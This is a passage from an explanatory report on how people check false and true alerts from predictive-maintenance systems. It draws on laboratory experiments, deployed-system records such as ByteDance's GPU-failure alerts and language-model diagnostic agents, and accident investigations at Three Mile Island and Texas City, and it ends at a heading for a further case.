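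When most alarms are false and people can't tell which are true, acting on some of them leads to fewer correct decisions than ignoring them all. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring every alarm makes 70% of decisions correct. Acting on a random 30% of alarms, which psychologists call probability matching, makes only 58% correct. The participants who mixed their responses at this PPV had no information that could separate true alarms from false ones. They acted on 47% of alarms on average, which would make about 51% of their decisions correct.

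Ignoring alarms also left more time for other work. Participants whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more chemical orders than those whose alarms had higher PPVs. The cry-wolf effect was therefore a fairly reasonable response to this scoring system, but it would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault is far worse than a needless stop. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to act on every alarm, like the ones airline pilots follow for collision-avoidance warnings.

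### With a check that takes eight seconds

In the next experiment, participants could open a menu, select the container and see an image of its temperature, which always showed the container's true condition. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Only two of the 32 participants with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored more than half of their alarms in the second part of the session. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. At 0.9, participants more often acted without checking, but only about a third did so for nearly every alarm.

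Participants made the right decision for 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. Participants with the least reliable alarms did best because they checked almost all of them. At 0.7, participants acted on more alarms without checking, and three in ten of those alarms were false. If a plant raises its model's PPV, its operators will probably check fewer alerts, and the false alerts they miss may cancel some of the benefit.

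Participants could also check green lights, and they checked far more of them when misses were slightly more common. They checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct (an NPV of 0.98), but about 40% when 93% were correct. Few plants could do the same, because machines normally show no alert and nobody can inspect 40% of the pumps without alerts every week. Plant operators may also not learn of a miss until the machine fails.

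### Over-checking and its cost

A participant who always ignored an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 would be wrong one time in ten, as would one who always acted on an alarm with a PPV of 0.9. Participants often accepted this risk at 0.9 but almost never at 0.1, where they kept checking even though most checks showed that the alarm was false. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking.

The scoring penalised both mistakes equally, so it cannot explain the difference. Participants may have felt that missing a bad container was worse, perhaps because they were imagining a real chemical plant. The researchers also suggest that people may generally find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an automatic system than one made by ignoring it.

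Checking took time from the other task. Participants whose alerts had PPVs of 0.5 or less completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the experiment without a check. The difference of about 14 orders was worth about 21 points.

The points gained from checking depend on the PPV. At a PPV of 0.1, about 42 in every 100 containers set off an alarm, and four of those were bad. Compared with ignoring every alarm, checking all 42 perfectly would correct four decisions, worth 16 points. At a PPV of 0.3, checking every alarm perfectly would correct about 14 decisions, worth 56 points. So checking everything was slightly wasteful at 0.1 and well worth the time at 0.3. This comparison is rough because the loss of 14 orders is an average for three groups and different people took part in the two experiments.

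In a plant, the costs may make checking much more worthwhile than it is in the laboratory, as they did for the slow-failure pump. Checking that looks excessive under the laboratory's scoring would then be correct.

Unreliable alarms can help people with one task while harming their work on others. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) used a flight simulation with three tasks, one of which had an alarm system. Participants did better on that task with alarms than without them, even when the alarms were only 69% reliable. But eye tracking and performance data showed that the group with the least reliable alarms put more effort into dividing its attention and did relatively worse on a task without alarm support. Measuring only how well plant staff handle alerts would not reveal such a loss.

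### Longer checks and busier operators

Manzey and colleagues then lengthened the check to about 14 seconds by having participants inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container. These participants checked slightly fewer alarms than those with the eight-second check, but the pattern across PPVs was much the same. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Checks of green lights fell more noticeably than checks of alarms.

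Adding another task had a larger effect. In the last experiment, participants also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order, which took at least 40 seconds. At a PPV of 0.1, they now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. When the NPV was 0.93, participants checked about 9% of green lights, compared with about 40% when they had less to do.

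These busier participants completed an average of 49.7 orders and 11.8 coolant changes, and neither figure differed significantly between the PPV groups. They seem to have kept up with their other tasks by checking less.

A manager who finds that operators are ignoring alerts should therefore look at their workload as well as the checking tool. The length of a check may still matter, because the experiments added only six seconds at a screen, while checking a pump could take a twenty-minute walk.

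### How well the results apply to a plant

The check in these experiments was always right, unlike most checks in a plant. The experiments therefore show how people use a perfect check, but not whether they notice when a check is weak or depends on the same faulty sensor as the alarm.

Events were also unusually frequent. Each block of 100 containers lasted about 13 minutes and produced 42 to 72 alarms, depending on the group. The pump model raises about five alerts a week across 100 pumps, so an engineer would need two to three months to see as many. During practice, participants also learned immediately when they made a mistake, whereas an engineer who ignores an alert may never find out whether it was true.

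The participants were students with no responsibility for real equipment, and they could act on an alarm with a single click. Manzey and colleagues warn that this may have made them more willing to act on high-PPV alarms than people would be at work. Stopping a real pump takes effort and costs money, so an operator might check first or look for a reason to wait.

Experiments from another laboratory give some support for the general effect of providing a check. Bliss reviewed several of his own experiments in which 50% to 75% of alarms were true. No more than 12% of people responded to nearly all alarms in the same way when they could check them, compared with as many as 52% when they could not.

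### Pooled results from other experiments

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, combined the results of 22 studies in which people used imperfect automation while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, the share that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points and the share they checked fell by about 5. People were more likely to check an alarm than to follow it without checking when PPV was below around 70%, and less likely above it.

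The 70% figure is less certain than the number of studies suggests. Only three articles, with 21 data points between them, measured how often people checked alarms. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues fit the selection criteria, so the figure may be based partly on the same students.

Schuler compares this figure with an earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon, who found that automation was more harmful than helpful when it was right less than about 70% of the time. He takes the similarity as evidence that people check when they should. This evidence is weak, because a system's overall accuracy is not the same as its PPV. The best PPV at which to stop checking also depends on costs, and was 46% for the slow-failure pump and about 3% for the fast-failure pump.

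An average over a whole session can also hide changes in behaviour. If someone follows every alarm for the first fifth of a session and ignores the rest, the totals look like those of someone who followed some alarms and ignored others throughout. In his own experiments, Schuler found that people adjusted how often they followed and checked the automation as they saw its results. They moved closer to the policy he had calculated to be best, and they accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to another task.

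Such adjustments can be slow and uneven. Schuler describes a ship-identification experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which the reliability of an automated aid changed between 55% and 95%. People's use of the aid grew slowly when it improved and fell more sharply when it got worse. Operators who have had months of false alerts may therefore still distrust a model for some time after the plant fixes it.

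### Graded alarms

Graded alarms show how likely a fault is, which should help people decide which alarms to check. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms improve decisions when no other information is available.

The benefit of graded alarms is less clear when people can check them. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, gave participants graded alarms and data for checking them. Changing the proportions of the grades did not affect performance. When the researchers made checking more demanding, graded alarms still had no advantage over alarms with a single level.

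This is a little surprising, since people should save an expensive check for the most uncertain alarms. Perhaps people who check nearly everything have little use for a grade. Workload may matter too. In a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, which Schuler reviews, a four-level alarm was better than a single-level one only when the main task was difficult. That experiment had only six students, although each completed thousands of trials.

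How a plant presents the probability may also affect how well people understand it. Schuler cites an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance of disease after a positive test. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. Operators should not have to calculate a PPV. A message such as "8 of the last 100 alerts like this were real faults" gives it to them directly, provided someone has followed up those 100 alerts.

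Telling people how reliable an automated system is may have only a modest effect on their behaviour. In Schuler's experiments, people told about the automation's reliability adjusted to it only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience.

### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The alarms in these experiments gave little more than a warning, but newer systems also offer a diagnosis and suggest what to do. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this kind of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the researchers divided them into four groups:

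- One group had paper procedures and saw all the alarms.
- Another had paper procedures and a system that filtered out less important alarms.
- Another had the filtered alarms and procedures on the screen.
- The last had all of this and an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed steps adapted to the situation.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest scenario, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, the cooling system had a problem that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while many alarms sounded, which amounts to taking provisional action while someone else goes to the equipment.

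In the two easier scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms than the group that had everything except the AI. In the nitrogen scenario, the AI group also set the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes. In the hardest scenario, the difference in error rates between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The researchers used two statistical models to estimate the chance of success in the hardest scenario, and the models ranked the groups differently:

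| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, all alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, filtered alarms | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures, filtered alarms and AI | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks first in one model and third in the other, so the experiment does not show whether AI support helps or harms in a difficult emergency. The evidence for filtering alarms is somewhat better, because in a direct comparison of error rates in this scenario, the group using paper procedures with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group using paper procedures without filtering.

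Participants in all four groups could open process displays to compare the AI's advice or the alarms with plant data, but the researchers did not directly measure how often people checked the advice. The AI group opened about as many process displays as the group without AI, so there is no clear sign that the AI made people look at plant data less. In the easiest scenario, though, the AI group opened fewer written procedures, probably because the AI had already listed the steps.

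In the logistic regression, participants who opened more process displays made fewer errors, after allowing for the scenario, the type of support and the number of alarms. Looking at the plant data may have helped, but people who understood the plant better may also have known which displays to open. The number of displays dropped out of the model when the researchers added questionnaire results on workload and situational awareness.

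All three scenarios began with a real fault, so the experiment shows how well AI support helps people respond to a true alert but does not test whether they would recognise a false one.

### A language-model assistant compared with a dashboard

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts and tables or a language-model assistant that answered questions about manufacturing data. Each participant completed three decision tasks of increasing complexity.

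The assistant reduced participants' reported mental effort and helped them finish the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions. Participants' ratings of their own data skills did not reliably predict who would benefit from the assistant.

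Each participant had only one of the two tools, so those with the assistant could not compare its answers with the dashboard. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people can ask a question in ordinary language and then inspect the evidence for the answer. That also seems sensible for industrial alerts, where an engineer may want a quick summary first and the sensor trends afterwards. But the tasks used fixed data and involved no developing fault, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a live alert. A dashboard would also not be an independent check if its charts and the assistant's answers came from the same faulty sensor.

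### Can an explanation verify an alert?

Many developers now add explanations to their models' alerts. For the example pump, an explanation might show that the inboard bearing's temperature contributed most to the alert, because the sensor read 52 °C and the model expected 41 °C. One argument for explanations is that operators can verify an alert if they can see the reason for it.

An explanation can only partly help people check an alert, because it comes from the same sensor readings. If a temperature sensor has drifted and the bearing is really at 41 °C, the explanation can describe the model's calculation correctly and still point to a fault that does not exist.

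The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let *x* be all the readings that the model received, and suppose that the explanation *e* depends only on those readings and the model. Then

P(fault | *x*, *e*) = P(fault | *x*)

Someone who already knew all the readings, the model and what they implied would learn nothing more about the pump from the explanation, but a real engineer does not know all of this. The model may use hundreds of signals, and an explanation can direct the engineer's attention to the few that matter, so that the engineer can compare them with other knowledge.

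An explanation of an alert can expose an error in the model's reasoning. If it shows that the alert came mainly from a sudden drop in motor current, an operator who has just switched the pump off will know without visiting the pump that the alert is false. An explanation may also show that the model has treated a hot day or a recent repair as a sign of wear.

An explanation can also raise doubts about a sensor. If an explanation had singled out the faulty alternator sensor at the Italian hydropower plant, an engineer could have seen that its reading differed from those of nearby sensors. But a small area of real overheating could produce the same pattern, so someone would still have had to check the sensor itself.

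The earlier pump figures show how much an explanation could help at best. Suppose again that sensor faults caused 398 of the 995 false alerts, and that an engineer can use explanations to reject all the others without rejecting any true alerts. The independent field reading is as accurate as before.

| What the engineer uses | True alerts remaining | False alerts remaining | Probability of wear |
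|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| The explanation | 90 | 398 | 18% |
| A positive field reading | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| The explanation and a positive field reading | 81 | about 20 | 80% |

Even when people use the explanations perfectly, more than four in five of the remaining alerts are false. The field reading is much better evidence of whether the bearing is worn, although it misses nine worn bearings that the model found.

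But with the explanations, the engineer would need to send a technician to only 488 alerts instead of 1,085, which would save about €179,000 over the 200 weeks at €300 per check. The field readings would also be more conclusive, because fewer false alerts would reach the technician. This is a strong argument for explanations, even if real ones would achieve only part of the saving.

The main risk is that a convincing explanation makes a check seem unnecessary. Figliè and colleagues cite research that links more elaborate explanations with greater over-reliance on AI. None of the experiments described here gave people a plausible explanation based on a faulty sensor, so they cannot show how often such an explanation would mislead an operator.

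A developer can reduce this risk by including something in the explanation that a technician can test. For the pump, the explanation could give the suspect sensor's location, the temperature the model expected under the current load, and the vibration pattern a worn bearing should produce. The technician could then measure temperature and vibration with handheld instruments. A temperature of 41 °C with normal vibration would be good evidence against the alert.

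## What records from deployed systems show

In a working plant, someone has to check whether an alert was right, and the record they make afterwards is often the only evidence. Experiments don't depend on such records because the researchers decide beforehand which alarms are true. Companies rarely publish their records, and those that do publish them don't all count the same things.

### From alert to recorded outcome

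Companies that run many similar machines often watch them from one monitoring centre, which may be hundreds of kilometres away. If the example pump belonged to such a fleet, its alert would go first to an analyst at the centre. The analyst would look at the sensor trends, compare the pump with its neighbours and check the operating log for a recent start, stop or repair. If none of these explained the alert, the analyst would call the site and ask for a field reading. A confirmed fault would lead to a work order telling maintenance staff what to do and to which machine. After the job, someone would record the findings, and the centre would close the alert.

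This chain contains two checks. The analyst's review takes minutes but uses only data from the plant's sensors, so a drifting sensor can cause errors in both the model's alert and the review. The field reading can add evidence the model didn't have, though it takes longer and costs more.

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* describes how analysts check alarms on a large paper machine. Vibration sensors on the bearings of its rollers and drying cylinders normally store a 6.4-second recording four times a day. Analysts can't review every recording, so they set limits for each component, and software raises an alarm when a recording exceeds one. An analyst then examines the signals and, if a fault has developed, writes a note or a work order.

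The notes are short and technical. One reads, in translation, "BPFO clearly visible in env3, but low levels. Keep watch". This means the vibration has the pattern of damage to a bearing's outer ring but is still weak. The analyst did not order a repair or dismiss the alarm, and later recordings would show whether the damage was growing.

According to the study, analysts consider fewer than 20% of alarms from systems like this one informative, but it gives no counts to support this figure. In interviews, analysts from two Swedish process companies and an equipment supplier asked for fewer false alarms, especially those caused by faulty cables and sensors.

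### A month of alerts from a GPU cluster

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published counts. It describes a model at the technology company ByteDance that predicts failures of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI software. One faulty GPU can stall a job that runs on many others.

The deployed model watches for remapping failures, in which a GPU can no longer replace damaged rows of its memory with spare ones. Every 20 minutes it scores new data on temperature, power draw and memory errors. An alert then leads to these steps:

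1. The computing jobs move from the suspected machine to others.
2. Engineers run diagnostics and stress tests and inspect the state of the hardware.
3. If they confirm a fault, the hardware goes for repair or back to the supplier.
4. If they do not, the machine returns to service or stays under observation.

Moving the jobs is a provisional action, like reducing the pump's load. It is easier here than in most plants because another GPU can take over the work. Operators can then stress-test the suspected machine by loading it heavily to see whether it fails, which few would do to a turbine.

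In one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, the system raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. This gives a positive predictive value of 80%, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 67% to 89% because there were only 50 alerts. The ten unconfirmed alerts were not necessarily false, since a machine can pass a stress test and still fail a week later.

ByteDance set the system to raise few alerts because each false alert leads to a migration and an inspection. The developers chose the threshold that gave the highest PPV while keeping the hit rate above a minimum. The system also keeps only the first alert from each host in any 48 hours. If every GPU received a score every 20 minutes, the month produced more than 21 million scores and about one unconfirmed alert for every two million scores.

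Sun and colleagues do not publish the deployed system's hit rate, because ByteDance keeps the total number of remapping failures confidential. But they had tested the method on older data from 313 GPUs, where they counted an alert as true if a maintenance ticket for the fault followed within 48 hours:

| Fault | Real faults | Detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that were true | Median warning time |
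|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping failure | 26 | 11 | 7 | 61% | 22 hours |
| Unexplained power error | 10 | 7 | 25 | 22% | 36 hours |
| High temperature | 15 | 12 | 7 | 63% | 23 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 17 hours |

(The paper gives rates, and the counts here are the smallest whole numbers that fit them.)

The share of true alerts (PPV) ranged from 22% to 67% within one fleet, which is another reason not to rely on a single figure for a whole programme. The model detected 11 of 26 remapping failures. The deployed version found 40 failures, and if it had the same hit rate, it would have missed about 55 others. It may have missed more, because ByteDance tuned it to avoid false alerts.

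The model raises an alert only if several of its latest scores are high, which filters out brief spikes. Without this rule, it would have detected 18 of the 26 remapping failures but raised 44 false alerts instead of seven.

ByteDance's 80% does not show that other industries can achieve the same. Its GPU model learned from records of past failures, while most industrial detectors have only healthy data to learn from. The model also compared each GPU with up to seven others doing the same task on the same host, and most plants cannot make as good a comparison.

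It is also unclear how independent the engineers' checks were from the model. The model already uses memory-error counts and data on remapped rows, so engineers who read the same counters would partly repeat its evidence. A stress test is a more independent check because it produces new evidence.

### Language-model agents on the paper machine

The paper-machine researchers also tested whether agents built on a language model could do some of the analyst's work. For each new recording, the agent received the five most similar recordings from other components and analysts' notes on those components. It could then request more data or give a diagnosis.

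In 130 past cases, the agent's diagnosis agreed with the analyst's note in 72 (55%), partly agreed in 20 and was wrong in 38. Partial agreement usually meant the agent had named more than one possible fault. A simpler method that searched for keywords in notes on similar recordings was right 36% of the time.

These results are weaker than they look because a second language-model agent marked each diagnosis by comparing it with the note. When a human analyst helped the researchers review the first ten cases, two of the marks proved misleading. In both cases, the note recorded a replacement but the diagnostic agent had found nothing critical, so the marking agent counted the diagnosis as wrong. The analyst judged both diagnoses correct, knowing that staff replaced these parts on a regular schedule and that the signals had shown no bearing fault.

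An agent like this could save analysts time when they review an alert, but it is not an independent check. It uses data from the same sensors as the monitoring system, and its information about faults comes from notes that earlier analysts wrote from those sensors' data.

### Aircraft maintenance

Companies that maintain aircraft are also concerned about false alerts. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that they are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

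Boeing, which supplies airlines with alerts about their aircraft, says it measures whether the alerts are effective. When an airline acts on an alert, the company wants to confirm that the alerted condition has been resolved. This confirmation is useful, but it does not prove that the diagnosis was right. If a mechanic disturbs a loose connector while replacing a valve, the alert may clear even though the old valve was fine.

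Examining the removed part is a stronger check than a cleared alert because it can show whether the part was worn. It can also reveal a wrong diagnosis if the workshop finds a different kind of damage. Boeing says that in its work on new diagnostic methods, inspections found raised values associated with degradation, and the components were then removed early for detailed teardown.

### Why test results cannot replace site records

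A plant with no records of its own may want to use a developer's test results instead. The detailed results of Blakely's comparison of a simulator and a real plant show how misleading that could be. The table gives the share of disturbed moments flagged by the best classical statistical detector and the best neural network, with false positives limited to 0.1% and disturbances at the second of four levels of severity:

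| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Sensor readings made noisier and less precise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Linked quantities moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
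| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural networks did far worse on the real plant than in the simulator for most disturbances. The classical detectors did just as well on the plant for five of the seven disturbances, but missed nearly all of the flow oscillation. The comparison slightly favours the classical group, because the table shows only the best detector in each group and there were four classical detectors and two neural ones. Even so, someone choosing a detector from the simulator results could not have predicted where it would fail.

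The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates, but only loosely. About 22% of pairs swapped order at the 0.1% limit, and Blakely does not claim that the link between the two rankings is statistically significant. The rankings seemed to vary more between types of disturbance than between the two facilities, so an engineer should test a detector on the kind of fault that matters most at the plant.

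The two facilities also differ in equipment and processes, so the drop in performance may not come from simulation itself. Rates from another real plant might be just as unreliable. But Blakely cites similar results from Hartung and colleagues, who tested 30 methods on the same simulated process and on two real pilot plants. The average scores on the real plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

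Even a correct false-alarm rate can be misread. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alerts a day and 1% means about 29. Blakely's plant data also contained no start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble, so his rates are weak evidence for what to expect in a plant that often starts and stops.

To get a reliable PPV, a plant has to follow up its own alerts. The pump fleet, with about five alerts a week, would need nine or ten weeks to collect 50. If four of them were true, the PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. That is precise enough for the slow-failure pump, because checking is the best choice at every value in that range.

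### Work orders without an analyst

Some companies skip the analyst's review for their most serious alerts. Agrawal, in *Closing the Insight-to-Action Gap*, argues that predictive maintenance usually fails because nobody acts on the alert in time, and less often because the model is inaccurate. An engineer may miss the alert on a dashboard, not know how to respond, or have no established way to start a repair. By the time someone creates a work order, it may be too late to prevent the failure.

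Agrawal, who heads data science at the aluminium company Novelis, describes a system that creates maintenance work orders automatically. For a high-severity alert, it sends the maintenance department an order listing the machine, the alert type, its severity, the sensor values and the detection method. Low-severity alerts go to an engineer instead. Plant engineers can change the boundary between high and low severity. Agrawal warns that creating an order for every threshold alarm would produce a backlog and erode trust.

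The article reports a "substantial reduction in unplanned downtime" at one site and sustained high accuracy, but gives no figures for either. It also says that every high-confidence detection led to a maintenance response. This shows that the handover from detection to maintenance worked, but any visits prompted by false alerts were still wasted.

In the pump example, an analyst who could recognise all the alerts not caused by sensor faults, as in the earlier calculation with explanations, would save at most about €179,000 in technician visits over 200 weeks. The fleet has 90 true alerts in that time, so the review would stop saving money if the delay added about €2,000 to the cost of each real fault. That threshold would be lower if the analyst were less accurate or the review itself were expensive. A review that takes an hour is probably worth keeping for a slowly wearing bearing, but one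 that leaves an alert unread for two weeks may not be.

Agrawal's article sometimes describes the alerts that create work orders as high-severity and sometimes as high-confidence, but a model can assign high confidence to a minor fault or low confidence to a dangerous one. An automatic order for a probable minor fault saves time at little risk. A dangerous fault may need immediate protective action even when it is unlikely, and a work order in a queue does not provide that.

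Without the analyst's review, the technician's inspection may be the only check left. It can be a better check than the analyst's, because the technician is standing beside the machine. But it works as a check only under certain conditions:

- **The order asks for an inspection before a repair.** "Measure the inboard bearing's temperature and vibration" invites the technician to test the alert, while "replace the inboard bearing" assumes that it is true.
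- **The technician uses evidence that the model did not have.** Reading the installed sensor's value on a tablet at the pump adds nothing except a walk.
- **The technician can close the order without a repair.** If the maintenance system or a supervisor treats such an order as unfinished work, some technicians will replace a part just to complete it.
- **The inspection comes soon enough.** An automatic order that waits three weeks in the maintenance queue has only moved the delay.

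The sensor values in the work order can help a technician find where to measure, but they can also bias the inspection. The technician should therefore write down the first reading before opening the model's diagnosis.

Agrawal recommends linking each alert to the action taken and its outcome, so that developers can use confirmed failures to validate alerts and inform retraining. Alerts should also be linked to work orders on which the technician found nothing wrong, so that developers learn when the model was mistaken.

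### Missed faults

Staff rarely inspect a machine without an alert, so even a complete record of alerts and inspections contains few missed faults. The record can show how many alerts were true, but not how many faults the model missed. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises in medicine when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

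The paper-machine study says that monitoring systems typically detect most faults, but some components in its database have no notes from the past five years. Those components may have been healthy throughout, or they may have had faults that never raised an alarm, so claims about high hit rates are hard to judge.

Blakely's results include a fault that a record could miss entirely. One detector looked for changes between consecutive readings, so it could not detect a constant shift in a sensor's value, and it scored no better than chance on the real plant at any severity. If a plant used only this detector, a sensor that suddenly read 10 °C too high might cause an alert at the moment of the jump, but staff who dismissed it would get no further warning.

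Random inspections could find faults the model missed, but they would be very expensive when faults are rare. Over 200 weeks, the pump model gives no alert in 18,915 pump-weeks, and a bearing is worn in only ten of them. A technician would have to inspect about 1,900 pumps without alerts to find one missed fault, at a cost of more than €560,000.

Using inspections that happen anyway is cheaper. After a breakdown, staff can check whether the model had raised an alert. Scheduled replacements, like the two on the paper machine, are also useful because staff remove the parts whether or not there has been an alert. If a technician examines each old bearing before throwing it away, staff can learn about faults the model missed for little more than the technician's time. These parts are much better than no sample, but they are not a random one, since scheduled work covers some machines and ages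 more than others.

### When "no fault found" is wrong

A "no fault found" entry may mean that the alert was false or that the check was too weak to detect the fault. On the paper machine, signs of cable and sensor faults can come and go, with normal recordings in between. Signs of bearing damage can also rise and then almost disappear. A technician who takes only one reading may therefore miss a real fault if its signs are faint or absent at the time.

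Mistakes in checking alerts distort the measured PPV. Suppose ByteDance's engineers detected 90% of real faults when they checked an alert and never confirmed a false one. Their 40 confirmed alerts would then imply about 44 real faults, so about four of the ten unconfirmed alerts would have been true and the measured PPV would be too low. Confirming healthy hardware as faulty would have the opposite effect, making the measured PPV too high.

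To interpret a technician's entry later, an analyst needs to know what the technician measured, with which instrument and at what load. The analyst can compare the alert's 52 °C with an entry such as "Handheld thermometer at the inboard bearing, 41 °C at full load", but not with "Checked OK", which gives no temperature.

### When an early repair hides the answer

A successful repair can also make an alert impossible to judge. When a technician replaces a bearing, the pump keeps running whether the old bearing was about to fail or had years left.

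Claims about avoided failures depend on what would have happened without the repair. Agrawal reports that the Novelis system helped avoid a critical failure with a material financial impact, and the operators of the Italian hydropower plants estimated the losses their detector prevented. Examining the old part can show whether it was damaged, but gives only a rough idea of how much longer it would have lasted.

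Early repair also affects the data for retraining. ByteDance retrains its model on a rolling window of 100 days, so after a few months all the training data come from a period when engineers were acting on alerts. If engineers remove a GPU before it fails, the developers have to decide whether to label that case as a failure. Basing the label on the engineers' inspection is reasonable, but labeling a GPU as failed only because it was removed would train the model as if its alerts were always right.

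A work order can introduce the same error. If it names a worn bearing as the suspected fault, the technician may enter "bearing wear" as the cause because it is already on the form. The next version of the model then learns from an unchecked diagnosis.

When a fault develops slowly, an analyst can preserve more evidence by delaying the repair and taking regular readings, as in the note about keeping watch. If the vibration grows, the alert was probably right, and if it stays level through several changes in load, the bearing may not need replacing. Delaying the repair is safe only if the readings are frequent enough to catch the fault before it becomes dangerous.

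## What accident investigations show about checks

Accident investigators start with a fault that somebody missed, which company records rarely include. They reconstruct what the instruments showed, who saw it and what they concluded. The four accidents here involved conventional sensors, indicator lights, alarms and leak-detection software, not machine learning. They are evidence about how people check a warning or a reassuring reading, but not about how well any model detects faults.

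### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened because the pressure of the reactor's cooling water was too high. It failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water kept escaping. The *Report Of The President's Commission*, published that October, found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether the valve had moved.

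The light could not reveal a stuck valve because it showed the control system's signal, which is the same whether or not the valve moves. In the odds calculation used for the example pump, such a light multiplies the odds of a stuck valve by one, leaving them unchanged.

The President's Commission also found that the plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to let operators check the valve, but it did not measure whether the valve was actually open or closed.

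The operators had other evidence. BTW Media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. None of these depended on the signal that controlled the light. Each might have had another explanation, but an open valve would account for all four. No instrument combined them to show directly the valve's position or how much water was left, so the operators had to make the connection themselves.

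The operators had time to check. According to BTW Media, about two hours and 22 minutes passed before they closed a second valve on the same line, called a block valve, and stopped the loss of coolant. In the meantime, they reduced the flow of emergency water into the reactor and continued to drain coolant from it.

The Commission concluded that poor training had left the operators unprepared, and that their mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident. They had never been specifically trained on the dangers of saturation, when the cooling water is hot enough to boil at its current pressure. The company that ran the plant believed saturation had occurred in an incident the year before but had not emphasised the hazard to them. A light showing the valve's actual position would have helped, but the operators also needed to know how an open valve would affect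 the other readings.

### Texas City: no working instrument to check against

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that processed liquid hydrocarbons. The level reading was wrong, and operators had no working instrument to compare it with. *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how a distillation tower flooded and its pressure rose too high. Liquid erupted from a vent stack, and the explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people.

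A badly calibrated transmitter showed operators that the level in the tower was falling. Workers would normally check the level through a sight glass, a window on the tower, but the glass was too dirty to see through. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and operators had no other indication of the level.

With a clean sight glass, a worker at the tower could have seen that the transmitter's reading was wrong. The best time to discover that the glass was too dirty to read was before the restart, when a delay would have reduced production but endangered nobody. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reports the investigators' view that the refinery should not have started the tower, because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already faulty.

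It was also possible to test the reading without a level instrument. Confusing instructions had led staff to close the valve that controlled the level by letting liquid out of the tower. With liquid going in and almost none coming out, the level had to rise, so someone who knew both facts could have worked out that the falling reading was wrong. But the outgoing shift had not told the next one about the condition of the equipment, and the written procedures did not identify a high level as a hazard.

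Of the three level devices, one was miscalibrated, one was dirty and one did not sound. All three depended on the same refinery for maintenance, and poor maintenance can be a common cause of failure even when devices share no parts. An engineer looking for shared wiring or a shared reference instrument might have called them independent.

This helps explain why the investigators' recommendations covered much more than the tower. The CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company. It asked the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to inspect refineries and chemical plants more often and enforce its rules more strictly. It also wanted OSHA to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts would affect safety. The accident is a reason for engineers planning alert checks to test the checking instruments too, and to consider delaying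 a start-up when none of them works.

### Marshall: leak alarms with a harmless explanation

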